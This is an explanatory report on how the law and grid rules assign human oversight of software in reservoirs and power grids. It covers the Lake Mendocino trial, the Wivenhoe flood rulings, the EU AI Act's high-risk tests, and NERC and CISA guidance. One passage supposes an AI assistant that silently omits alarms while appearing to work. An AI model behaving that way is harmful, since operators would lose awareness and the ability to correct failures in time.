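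A committee of public agencies and researchers applied for permission to run the trial on 1 November 2017, and the commander of the Corps' South Pacific Division approved the request on 1 November 2018. During the trial, the Corps' San Francisco office still decided every release above the guide curve. Its engineers could choose the old manual's release, the software's or their own, and then see the simulated effects downstream. From the second winter, they could also draw the lake below the curve before a major storm, but only if Sonoma Water's leadership agreed.

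The first winter was wet. In February 2019 forecasters failed to predict that a storm would stall over the area, which left engineers less time than usual to make room in the lake. They held nearly 10,000 extra acre-feet in mid-March but released it by early April, so the season ended with no gain. The second winter was Ukiah's third driest in 127 years, and the lake ended it with 19% more water than the old rules would have produced, a gain of over 11,000 acre-feet. The engineers managed the lake safely, but two winters are a short test.

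In the drought that followed, the lake fell to about 12,500 acre-feet, according to CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines*. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* concludes that without the extra water saved in 2020, the lake would probably have run dry in October 2021.

Talbot and Yeates, who work on the Corps' programme, value the 2020 saving at about $11 million, or roughly $1,000 per acre-foot, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2026). By the rule in the example, an engineer facing a 20% chance of a flood should give up that much water only if the flood would cause more than $44 million of damage. Engineers may be more cautious than this calculation implies. Jasperse and colleagues report that operators would regard any use of the emergency spillway as a failure, although the dam's designers expected it to spill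 in floods rarer than about one in 50 years.

The committee also used simulations and 16 measures to compare four forecast-based plans with the old rules. The table gives the change in the median amount of water stored on 10 May, and each plan's average rank on three groups of measures at Lake Mendocino. A rank of 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Plan | Water on 10 May | Flood safety | Water supply and fish | Recreation, power, lake banks and gate changes |
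|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 15-day forecasts, no guide curve | +27% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 15-day forecasts with a winter limit (used in the trial) | +15% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, with refilling from mid-February | +20% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Five-day forecasts | +18% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

None of the four plans ranked first on every measure. The one that saved the most water would have cut the city of Ukiah's hydropower by 13%, and all four would have made a campground harder to reach. The committee recommended the plan that starts refilling in mid-February. Averaging the plans' ranks across measures is a value judgement, because it gives the campground road the same weight as protecting the lake's banks.

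The Corps approved a new manual on 8 October 2025. Talbot and Yeates call it the first to formally include this flexibility, although DVIDS, a US military news service, reported that a Corps official had made a similar claim about the 2018 manual for Folsom Dam. The public could comment on a draft environmental assessment until mid-August 2025. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, from the local water district RRFC, explains that the draft relied on a single five-day forecast instead of the trial's 15-day set of forecasts, and that the Corps' operators "retain full operational control and authority".

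Sonoma Water still runs the 15-day tool at least once a day in winter and spring. Its staff use their judgement to turn the results into recommendations, which the Corps considers when it decides on releases. The software therefore serves as decision support. Sonoma Water reports that the new manual increased storage by 20% in its first year.

Saving more water does not determine who gets it. In 2021, many farms along the upper Russian River lost their supply completely. Don McEnhill of the conservation group Russian Riverkeeper told CBS News that the state should order cuts of 20% early in a dry year rather than wait and cut some users off. Farmers would lose water to early cuts even in years when rain later refilled the lake, so his proposal is a gamble on the weather, like releasing water before a storm.

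### Wivenhoe: following a written rule

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Queensland, Australia, supplies the city with water and protects it from floods. In January 2011, four engineers ran it and the neighbouring Somerset Dam under a flood manual that ranked preventing dam failure first, keeping urban areas dry second, and keeping rural bridges open third.

A ranking is stricter than a set of weights, because under a ranking no number of closed bridges can outweigh a flooded street. But a ranking alone does not settle how likely a city flood must be before an engineer should accept the certain closure of a bridge, which is the same problem as setting the ratio in the example.

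Extreme rain fell from 9 to 11 January. By the 11th, the engineers had to release large volumes of water to keep Wivenhoe Dam from failing, while tributaries below it were also running high. Thousands of people and businesses later joined a lawsuit led by the owner of a flooded sports shop, who argued that the engineers should have released water days earlier.

In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales agreed, finding that releases from Wivenhoe had supplied between 39% and 51% of the river's peak flow at Moggill, just above the urban area. The manual required engineers to use rainfall forecasts and to put the city ahead of the bridges, and the judge held that they had done neither properly. He attributed this to "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted" rather than to mistakes made under pressure.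 He held the engineers' employers liable, with Seqwater, which owned the dams, responsible for 50% of the damages, the contractor SunWater for 30% and the State of Queensland for 20%.

SunWater and the state settled, but Seqwater appealed and won. Part of the New South Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) depends on how the release term in the storage equation is treated. The manual told engineers to choose a strategy from the water level they predicted. With 85 units stored, 30 expected to flow in and a release of 15 planned, the prediction is 115 if they ignore the release and 100 if they count it. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring them to ignore releases, which called for stronger action sooner, and the findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on that reading. The appeal judges held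 that the engineers could reasonably count releases.

The appeal judges agreed that the engineers had to consider forecast rain, but found no duty to lower the water in the dams below its normal full level before a flood. They also applied a more lenient test from Queensland law, under which a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no comparable authority could properly consider it reasonable. Departing from the manual did not by itself meet that test.

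The appeal judges therefore treated the manual as guidance for professionals rather than a legal code, and asked whether the engineers could reasonably have read it as they did. The judges also counted it in Seqwater's favour that its two engineers had followed a strategy set by the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater. SunWater had already settled, so the appeal did not decide whether it was liable for his choices. The lawsuit was against the engineers' employers, so responsibility rested with organisations throughout.

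These rulings concern negligence in one Australian state, and people rather than software had recommended the strategy. But although four engineers and several judges could disagree about whether to count releases, a programmer turning such a manual into code would have to pick one reading, and the software would apply it in every flood. The Lake Mendocino software also begins by assuming no releases, but only to calculate how large a release is needed.

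### Where does AI come in?

There is little evidence of AI deciding how water is shared. Sonoma Water does not describe its release tool as AI, and the tool's method, which counts forecasts and simulates the lake, does not need machine learning. Jasperse and colleagues discuss machine learning mainly as a way to correct errors in weather forecasts.

Such corrections can change a release without anyone changing the goal. If a correction lowers the chance of the storm in the example from 20% to 15%, a release is justified only if the flood would cost about 5.7 times as much as the lost water, rather than four times. An engineer whose agency treats the flood as five times as costly would then keep water she would otherwise have released. She may approve the release plan without ever seeing the correction.

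Human forecasters also adjust the computer models' rainfall forecasts before the river forecasts go out. Jasperse and colleagues cite a 2010 finding that these adjustments improved accuracy by 10 to 30%, though this may not hold for newer models. The usefulness of release software depends on the local weather too. According to Talbot and Yeates, rain forecasts are most skilful in the western United States and less so in the centre and south-east, so a rule that works at Lake Mendocino could be too risky in Georgia.

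The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is too limited to establish who usually makes the decisions in irrigation and city water networks. Suppliers sell machine-learning tools that time irrigation, look for leaks and schedule pumps. Their product descriptions, like those of battery-trading software, do not show whether staff approve the software's commands.

What the software controls also matters. An irrigation controller may choose when to water a field, while officials decide how much water the farm may take. Pump software may fill a water tower at night, when electricity is cheap, as long as the pressure stays above a minimum. If the utility lowers that minimum to save money, people on the top floors may be unable to shower, even though the software works correctly.

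### More time than electricity, but the same conflict over goals

Releasing the extra water from Lake Mendocino takes about two days, and the water then takes one to three days to pass the flood-prone town of Guerneville. Engineers therefore need a reliable forecast three to five days ahead. They receive new forecasts once a day, or several times a day in a large storm, whereas the Texas dispatch software produces 288 sets of instructions a day. One person can examine a daily recommendation properly, so waiting for human approval does little harm.

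Extra time does not guarantee a good decision. The Wivenhoe engineers worked on the flood for days, and the trial judge still found serious errors. Water decisions can also be harder to reverse. A grid operator can change a plant's output five minutes later, but an engineer cannot recover water that has left the dam. If she releases it too late, it may reach the town together with the flood.

The conflict over goals is as sharp as in an electricity shortage, and governments settle much of it before any software runs. In December 2025, the US Bureau of Reclamation adopted a new plan for the Central Valley Project, a large network of dams and canals in California. The Bureau's *Reclamation updates long-term operation plan for the Central Valley Project* (2025) links the plan to an executive order and describes its aim as maximising water deliveries while maintaining protections for endangered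 fish. This makes deliveries the objective and fish protection a constraint. A plan that instead maximised fish survival and guaranteed farms a minimum delivery could lead to very different releases.

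## When does European law require a human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, roughly a part that exists for safety or whose failure would endanger people or property. Much of the AI on power grids only forecasts, recommends or cuts costs, and the European Commission would not class most of it as high-risk. The requirement therefore does not depend on how much a system does by itself. Software that trades battery power unattended all day may not need an overseer, even though a tool that advises on shutting down part of a grid may need one.

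### What must an overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as the circumstances call for it, those people must be able to do five things:

| What Article 14 requires | What it could mean in a control room |
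|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knowing that the forecast is unreliable in a storm |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Looking at the line measurements before accepting a plan |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "safe" includes the loss of another line |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Choosing a different plan |
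| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspending it and running the grid another way |

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. On a grid, a control-room operator who is on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if she understands the software and can stop it in time. Providing a stop button is easier than ensuring that the system halts in a "safe state". If an operator suspended an autopilot like Switzerland's, someone or something else would have to start buying balancing energy within minutes.

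Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes deployers' duties as managing the risks of a system in practice, including by assigning competent human oversight. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Ofqual's advisers would not have met the authority requirement, because they had no power over its grading algorithm. Neither article limits how many recommendations one person may have to check.

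### Which systems count as high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its second point covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or electricity, gas, heating or water supplies. A system can be important to the electricity supply and still fall outside the list if its provider does not intend it as a safety component.

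The most detailed guide to these words is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment on 19 May. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use the guidelines as a benchmark. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft on 12 November, and the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* says the final text is expected by the end of 2026.

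The Act applies only to software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A protective relay that compares a current with a threshold infers nothing, so the devices that make a grid's fastest decisions are probably outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers an ordinary dispatch program. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its list of technologies for the bodies that assess AI systems includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation", so legislators evidently think that some optimisation systems count as AI systems.

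McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, sets out three conditions, all of which an AI system must meet to be high-risk under this point:

- The provider intends it as a safety component.
- It serves the management or operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- A national government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

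In the electricity sector, governments can designate suppliers, network companies, power producers, market operators and market participants, according to the Florence School of Regulation. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a designated company but not at one that hasn't been designated. Designated companies do not have to reveal their status to software suppliers and can simply ask for a compliant product in their purchasing documents. A software supplier that receives no such request may not know that its tool has become high-risk.

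The Commission also reads "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity by doing one of six things: detecting danger, detecting maintenance needs that threaten the structure, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, or supervising another system that does any of these. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft excludes systems that merely support, inform or organise, and those that optimise performance, efficiency or cost. It also excludes tools used only for cybersecurity.

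Since July, the draft has had to be read alongside the Omnibus, which rewrote the definition. In short form:

safety component = its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, **or** its failure endangers people or property

Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so an optimiser can still be a safety component. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from the draft's chapter on consumer and industrial products, software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Its provider may care only about efficiency, but the software is a safety component because a fault could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, an explosion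 or a fire.

Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities can check the classification. In Germany, the central authority is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates the electricity networks. Classification depends heavily on the provider's intended purpose, which the European Commission looks for in manuals, sales material and technical documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes a high-risk use.

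A grid company can also become a provider. If it buys a general-purpose language model and turns it into an agent that supports shutdown decisions, it takes on the provider's duties in addition to its own.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page with examples from the draft, applies the test to individual systems. These are the most relevant to energy and water:

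| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning a control room of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several; it does not act by itself |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Finding anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
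| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Guarding a site with cameras, radar or drones | Yes | It directly protects the infrastructure |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Sensing pressure in a water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
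| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |

The exclusion of demand forecasting is the easiest to defend. If the forecast is 10 MW too low, governors and reserves make up the difference without using the forecast. But the exclusion is justified only where those systems are adequate, and the Commission does not explain how a provider should establish this at each customer's site.

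An outage-warning system can fail by giving a false warning or by giving none, as when FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working in Ohio in 2003. The Commission is right that a false warning creates no outage, but that argument covers only the first kind of failure. The Commission would answer that it assumes the tool is "one measure" among others. But FirstEnergy had no other adequate way to monitor its grid, and a tool in that position should not benefit from the exclusion. It is also hard to see why predicting a sewage overflow is a safety function when predicting a power cut is not.

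The exclusion of imbalance forecasts is the most open to challenge. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies, lead to poor dispatch and affect the stability of the grid, but it excludes the system because the link to harm is not direct. Legislators adopted Article 6(1b) after the Commission wrote this example. The test in that article is whether a failure "would endanger health and safety", and it does not contain the word "direct". The Commission may have to explain in the final version why it keeps the example.

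Providers cannot avoid a high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless parts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission would treat several AI systems, including linked AI agents, as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision. A demand forecast is not high-risk by itself, but if it feeds a second AI system that chooses which circuits to disconnect, the two together may well be.

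### Can a human check remove the duty of human oversight?

The two anomaly detectors in the table do almost the same job, searching data from a working grid for unusual patterns and passing the results to people. The European Commission classes one as high-risk because it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. The Commission excludes the other, which finds anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator", reasoning that it merely enriches the operator's decision.

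Taken literally, this makes a human check a reason to drop the legal requirement for human oversight. It is also hard to reconcile with a general rule in the same draft. According to Mondaq, the Commission holds that human involvement does not affect classification, because it does not change a system's purpose. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reads the draft the same way. A person also makes the decision in the high-risk example, since that software only supports decision-making.

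A more charitable reading is that the two tools differ in purpose and the human check is incidental. The Commission mentions that the excluded tool's results might serve as a basis for future improvements to the grid. An engineer who reviews last month's anomalies can overlook one without causing a power cut, whereas an operator deciding whether to shut down a line may rely on the software immediately. The Commission probably meant to draw this distinction, but its wording does not limit the exclusion to later analysis.

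A supplier could easily exploit this ambiguity by writing in its manual that an operator checks every alert and concluding that the tool is not high-risk. The rules meant to make that check effective would then not apply. The supplier would have no duty under Article 14 to design the tool so that the operator can understand and override it, and her employer would have no duty under Article 26 to give her the training and authority to do so. Only a general duty to promote staff knowledge of AI would remain, and the Omnibus weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

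Article 6(3) of the Act separately exempts systems that fall within Annex III but do only narrow or preparatory work. A provider that uses this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. A provider that decides its product is not a safety component has no equivalent duty to register it, so authorities might not hear of the product. McCann FitzGerald expects the Article 6(3) exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than preparatory work.

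### What about software that dispatches batteries by itself?

None of the Commission's published energy examples covers an optimiser that dispatches batteries without approval, so the analysis below is inferred from the Act and the related examples and is not an official position.

Suppose a company's software learns to forecast prices and sends charging commands to batteries with a total power of *P* megawatts. The software is probably an AI system because it learns from data. Energy storage is on the EU's list of essential services, so a government could designate the company as a critical entity, though it may not do so if the company is small. The software's purpose is profit, which falls under performance optimisation. Whether the law requires a human overseer then depends on what happens if the software fails.

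The worst sudden error is probably to switch every battery from full discharge to full charge. The grid loses the power the batteries were supplying and has to supply the same amount to them:

change in the grid's balance = 2*P*

With one 50 MW battery, the change is 100 MW, which a large grid's reserves can absorb, and the harm falls mainly on the owner. With a fleet of 2,000 MW, the change is 4,000 MW. Grid operators in continental Europe hold their fastest reserves against a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so a 4,000 MW error could trigger automatic power cuts (load shedding), which can endanger people. By this reasoning, Article 6(1a) excludes the software for the single battery, while Article 6(1b) makes the software for the fleet a safety component.

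The provider could reasonably reply that relays and reserves work independently of its software, like the separate safety systems on the gas pipeline, and that the harm would be indirect, as with imbalance forecasts. But the Commission's traffic examples support the opposite conclusion. It excludes software that analyses traffic without itself triggering changes, and includes a system that adjusts the traffic lights. Software that sends commands to batteries is more like the second system. If the company also sells the batteries' power as frequency reserve, the provider can hardly claim that the software serves "solely" non-safety purposes.

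A provider could reduce the danger by using a separate controller to prevent the fleet from changing its output by more than a few hundred megawatts a minute. A fault in the optimiser would then leave the grid time to respond, which would weaken the case for calling the optimiser a safety component. This limit would be a better ground for exclusion than a promise that someone will monitor the system.

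The condition about critical entities leaves a gap. Forty companies that each own a 50 MW battery and use the same software could together cause the same 4,000 MW swing. If no government had designated any of them as a critical entity, the software would not be high-risk under Annex III for any of them.

### Should the definition be narrow?

One argument for a narrow definition is the amount of work that high-risk status requires. A provider has to assess and reduce the product's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the product conforms to the Act and register it, among other duties. Legislators wrote in the European Union's Omnibus that the old definition could extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified. If compliance delayed a forecasting tool as good as Switzerland's, safety would also suffer because operators would rely on worse forecasts for longer.

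A wide definition could also distort the choice of technology. The Act does not cover a conventional program that infers nothing, however much damage it could do. If every AI forecast were high-risk, a grid company might keep an older, less accurate program to avoid the paperwork. And electricity networks already have relays, reserves and the N-1 test to contain the errors of any single tool, whether or not it uses AI.

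The Florence School of Regulation reports complaints that the definition is too narrow and may exempt demand-side management, which includes the remote control of customers' heating and cooling. The draft excludes most smart-home products if a fault would cause only discomfort or higher bills. A programme like the one that locked thermostats in Colorado might therefore be exempt, even though the heat could endanger some customers.

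The requirement for a direct link to harm is easier to apply to a bridge or a fire alarm than to a power grid. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout found many interacting factors and no single cause. In such a failure, one could argue that almost every contributing system was linked to the harm only indirectly.

Harm can also occur when nothing has failed. For example, software set to keep as many homes warm as possible may leave old homes cold. The part of the definition that concerns failure does not obviously cover this, because the harm comes from the software's objective. The Act also gives the people in those homes little help. It grants a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, but exempts critical infrastructure.

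Liability law fills only part of the gap. The EU withdrew a proposed AI liability directive and extended its rules on defective products to software instead. According to the Florence School of Regulation, those rules do not cover damage that a faulty AI system causes to the electricity network, so a network company would have to rely on national law, which varies by country.

The narrow reading is convincing where independent equipment would limit the effects of an error, as with most demand forecasts, but less so where a provider merely assumes that such equipment exists or that an operator will notice the mistake. The final guidelines could answer much of the criticism by requiring providers to show which other safeguard would catch a failure, and by no longer citing a human check as a reason for exclusion.

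### When do the duties begin?

No grid or water company has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Legislators justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so companies should not count on another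 extension.

Older systems are largely exempt. If a provider puts a high-risk system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the Omnibus has superseded that date. The exemption covers a type and model, not just individual units, so a supplier that lawfully sells its first unit in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2031 without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. It is less clear whether retraining a forecasting model on new data would count as a significant design change.

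Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. This deadline could apply to some power grid operators because the state owns them, although a state-owned company is not necessarily a public authority. TenneT, which the Dutch state owns, already uses GridOptions to choose switching plans. Even if GridOptions were high-risk, TenneT would not have to meet Article 26 for the present design until August 2030 if it counts as a public authority, or at all if it does not.

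## What do grid rules and regulators outside the EU require?

In North America, binding rules make grid companies responsible for keeping the grid reliable and require certified people in the control room. The main standards for running the grid neither require a person to approve what software does nor forbid software to act alone. Non-binding advisory documents call for human approval, and a California bill that has not become law would require it. Some US states have only begun to ask utilities what AI they use.

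### NERC's rules bind the company

NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States because section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC, the energy regulator, approve them. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved revised standards for operating the grid. The inquiry into the 2003 blackout had called for mandatory standards of this kind.

The central standard is NERC's TOP-001, *Transmission Operations*, described here as it stood in May 2025. It applies mainly to organisations that run transmission lines and those that match supply with demand. Each "shall act to maintain the reliability" of its area, either directly or by issuing operating instructions to others. NERC puts a similar duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee a wider region.

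When a line exceeds its operating limit, the company must start its plan for relieving it, but an automatic device can fulfil part of this duty. As proof, NERC accepts operators' logs, records of plants the company redispatched, or the settings of "automatically switched equipment", so a company can comply by showing that a switch it had set in advance relieved the line.

Suppose software detects 80 MW on a line that can carry 70 and automatically reroutes the power within 20 seconds. TOP-001 does not require a control-room operator to approve this, but the company must tell its reliability coordinator how it brought the line back within its limit. If rerouting the power overloads another line, the company is still responsible, because its duty to maintain reliability has no exception for faulty software.

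Power plants and local network companies must comply with operating instructions unless they physically cannot, or unless doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They cannot refuse because of cost. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a target that dispatch software sends by itself probably does not count as one. Market rules do much to enforce such targets instead, for example by charging plants in Texas that stray too far from them. In an emergency, though, a grid company may still need a person who can give an order that others are legally bound to follow.

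TOP-001 also requires the company to ensure that a person or software assesses the grid's condition at least once every 30 minutes. Checks at that interval might have revealed the lost lines in Ohio in 2003, but the Iberian grid collapsed far too quickly for them to help.

### What authority does the control-room operator get?

TOP-001 explicitly requires companies to give individual operators one power, "the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance" of monitoring and control equipment and the related communication links. An IT department that wants to restart the alarm system during a storm needs the operator's consent. If the company relies on an AI tool to monitor the grid, a planned update that takes the tool offline presumably needs the operator's consent too. However, the rule doesn't cover introducing new equipment, so it gives operators no say over whether the company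 installs software that runs the grid automatically.

The Ohio blackout exposed the lack of a specific duty to warn neighbours when alarm software failed. Companies must now notify their reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of any unplanned outage of monitoring or control equipment that lasts 30 minutes or more. Someone still has to notice the outage, and FirstEnergy's operators noticed theirs too late. An AI assistant that left out alarms would be even harder to report, because it would still appear to be working.

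Companies must also use the strictest limit when their operating limits differ. If one company's learning software rates a shared line at 80 MW and the neighbour's engineers rate it at 70 MW, both must keep to 70 MW. A mismatch between two companies' relay settings contributed to the German failure of 2006. The requirement constrains AI, although AI is not named in it, because software that calculates a looser limit cannot override a stricter one.

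### Does the certification rule cover software?

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003) requires companies to staff every real-time operating position that performs reliability-related tasks with a certified operator. Any failure to do so is a severe violation. FERC approved the current version, PER-003-2, in November 2018.

PER-003 partly answers Choi's question about whether certification would apply to AI. It requires certification for people who fill a position and does not mention software. Each company lists its own positions, and the standard sets no minimum number. If software took over all the balancing work that two people used to share, the company might argue that only one position remained. PER-003 does not settle whether that argument would be correct, although the duty to keep the grid reliable would limit how many positions the company could cut.

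The rule for trainees is clearer. An uncertified person may perform a reliability-related task only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the task. The drafters explained in NERC (2010) that no trainee should be left in control of the grid. Their draft footnote covered people "learning or observing" the work, while the later text covers anyone who performs it without a certificate.

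A company could sensibly supervise an autopilot as it would a trainee, with a certified operator at the position who watches the software and is responsible for its work but does not have to approve each action. PER-003 does not require this, because its footnote concerns "personnel". As written, the standard requires closer supervision of a trainee who buys 25 megawatt-hours of balancing energy than of software that buys the same amount.

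The trainee rule would also be harder to apply to software than to a trainee. An experienced operator can follow one trainee's decisions, ask for reasons and take over. If the software acts several times a minute, she can be formally responsible without having the time or information that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility.

PER-003 requires certified operators to show competence in areas such as emergency operations, voltage control and protection. It lists eight areas for reliability coordinators, five for companies that run lines and four for those that balance supply and demand, but none is specifically about judging automated recommendations. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005) could fill that gap, because it requires a systematic training programme based on a list of each company's real-time tasks. If a company lists supervising an AI system as a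 task, it must train people to do it. But each company writes its own list, so the training depends on whether managers recognise supervision as a separate task.

An advantage of these standards over the EU's AI Act is that the company has the same duty whether it uses a neural network, a linear program or a paper checklist. The duty therefore still applies when a company uses a conventional dispatch program, which falls outside the Act if it does not infer anything. The disadvantage is that TOP-001 and PER-003 do not require a supplier to design software that an operator can understand, override and stop safely.

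### NERC's advice is stricter than its rules

In its 2024 white paper on AI, NERC said the operator should have the final input on actions that AI generates, but a company that disregards this does not violate any standard.

The white paper's advice suits a tool that proposes a switching plan for tomorrow, but it is harder to apply to dispatch in Texas. If ERCOT replaced its conventional software with a learning system and followed the advice literally, a person would have to approve a set of targets every five minutes, even though the conventional software does the same job without approval.

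A learning system's choices are harder to predict and explain than a conventional program's, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But the risk also depends on what the software controls. A learning system that can change a plant's output by only 5 MW may need less supervision than a conventional program that can shut the plant down.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

The most detailed advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, led the work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The NSA, another American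 partner, announced the guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

The agencies advise companies to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. They don't ban such control or set a threshold for it. A person may catch an unsafe command, but waiting for one adds delay, so conventional automation is the better choice when the AI is already too slow for the equipment.

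The agencies suggest that companies use their existing process for approving changes to review advice from software that only makes recommendations. They are more cautious about software that acts, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". If AI changes the control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger a human check. For example, an AI system could adjust a pump freely between two pressures but would have to wait for a human check before going outside that range.

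CISA and ASD's ACSC also ask companies to prepare for the AI to fail. They say companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output can get before they return to conventional automation or manual control, and should include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures. The agencies add that staying involved keeps people trained for emergencies, an argument close to Bainbridge's.

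They recommend comparing the number of false alarms with how common real faults are. Let *b* be the share of readings that contain a real fault, *d* the share of those faults that the software detects, and *f* the share of healthy readings that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alerts that are real is:

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 readings come from failing equipment. Software that detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings finds nine of the ten, but also raises about 100 false alarms. A supplier could truthfully advertise this software as 99% accurate, even though only about 8% of its alerts are real and an operator learns that most of them can be ignored.

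Several of the recommendations concern supplier contracts and the connection to equipment. Buyers should ask suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and should keep the ability to disable AI features. Data should flow out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access back into it, as with GridCompanion's read-only connection. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an operator or an AI agent sent the command to open a breaker.

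According to the guidance, existing AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. The agencies consider it an open question whether tools that explain an AI's reasoning are good enough for industrial use. They write that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but leave each company to decide which people hold that responsibility.

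### NIST has announced a profile but not written it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, plans to write a version of its general AI risk management framework for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in *Concept Note* on 7 April. This version, called a profile, will guide companies and help them explain their requirements to developers. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered only the concept note and listed the framework itself as under revision.

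People have different roles in the note's examples. In one, optimisation systems should cope with adverse conditions by gradually reducing their performance and alerting human supervisors to take further measures, which puts the supervisors on the loop at most. Another example calls for "human-in-the-loop oversight", but it concerns monitoring compliance and risk, which is rarely urgent. A third, in which AI agents respond to cyberattacks autonomously, relies on tested limits and doesn't mention a person.

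These are illustrations, and NIST may change them. If the profile keeps the distinction, it will be more practical for a grid than a general call for human approval. Sheh and Stanley also promise to reconcile the definitions used in AI and infrastructure. That would clarify terms such as "in the loop", but it won't determine which arrangement a particular system needs.

### States want to know what utilities use

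On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission voted to require the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the review will cover how they use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, around mid-November. Walton's (2026) *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* reports that the review covers gas, water and electric utilities.

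New York's utilities increasingly use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service told the commission that a failure or misconfiguration of such systems is "a new risk category" for it to consider. The commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed. One utility, National Grid, promised to provide the requested inventory.

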